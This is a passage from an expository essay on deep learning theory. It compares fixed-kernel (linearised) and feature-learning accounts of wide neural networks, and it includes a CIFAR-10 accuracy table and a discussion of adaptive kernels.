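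The same calculation suggests why the limits differ. Under $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, a network can fit any finite set of labels by shifting every neuron slightly, and the probability of such a fit does not go to zero as the width $m$ grows. The probability that all the neurons form copies of a small circuit is of order $p^m$, with $p < 1$. At very large widths, the posterior therefore consists almost entirely of networks with slightly shifted neurons, even if the circuit would predict the labels of new inputs much better.

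Guarantees about the posterior may not hold for trained networks. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent finds a typical draw from the posterior. For parities, the search could take very long even if few examples are enough in principle. In the essay *generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob adds that the bounds worsen so quickly with depth that they are of practical interest only for two or three layers, and that real networks are not close to the infinite-width limit. Vaintrob also calls the division into kernel and mean-field behaviour a "false dichotomy", because some systems show both at once.

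### The case for the linear theory

The strongest results against fixed kernels use targets that depend on a few hidden directions or coordinates. Feature learning helps less without such structure. If the target is a linear function of all $d$ coordinates, any method needs about $d$ examples to determine the $d$ unknown coefficients. The lower bound on error that Ba and colleagues derive for fixed kernels is then zero, and kernel regression can learn the target from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

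The linear theory is also accurate on small tasks that meet its conditions, such as the ensembles of Lee and colleagues. For classification with a penalty on weight movement, Plenk and colleagues found that outputs sampled from the linear theory closely matched those of networks retrained from different starting weights. One of their examples has one-dimensional inputs and three classes. The theory's main practical use is to predict the spread between runs in such cases without training a large ensemble.

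On images the comparison is less clear than it first appears. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, once normally and once with the output multiplied by $10^7$ to make training linear. They compared them with published results for linear methods that do not learn features:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
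| VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Linear classifier on random features | – | 84.2% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did far worse than the standard ones, partly because their training was unfinished and they had not fit their own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a poorly conditioned kernel, whose small eigenvalues make many directions train extremely slowly. They cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that avoids the problem and reaches 77.4% accuracy without data augmentation. Huang and Yau report from the same work that convolutional networks beat their infinite-width kernels by 5 to 6 percentage points. A fixed kernel can therefore explain most of the accuracy of some networks, but not the best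 results.

Kernels remain useful after the linear approximation has failed. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) shows that infinitely wide networks with feature learning also make the same predictions as a kernel method, both in Bayesian learning and after gradient flow with a penalty on the weights. The kernel is the one at the end of training. Computing it requires solving equations that involve the labels, whereas $\Theta$ and $K$ depend only on the inputs and the distribution of the initial parameters.
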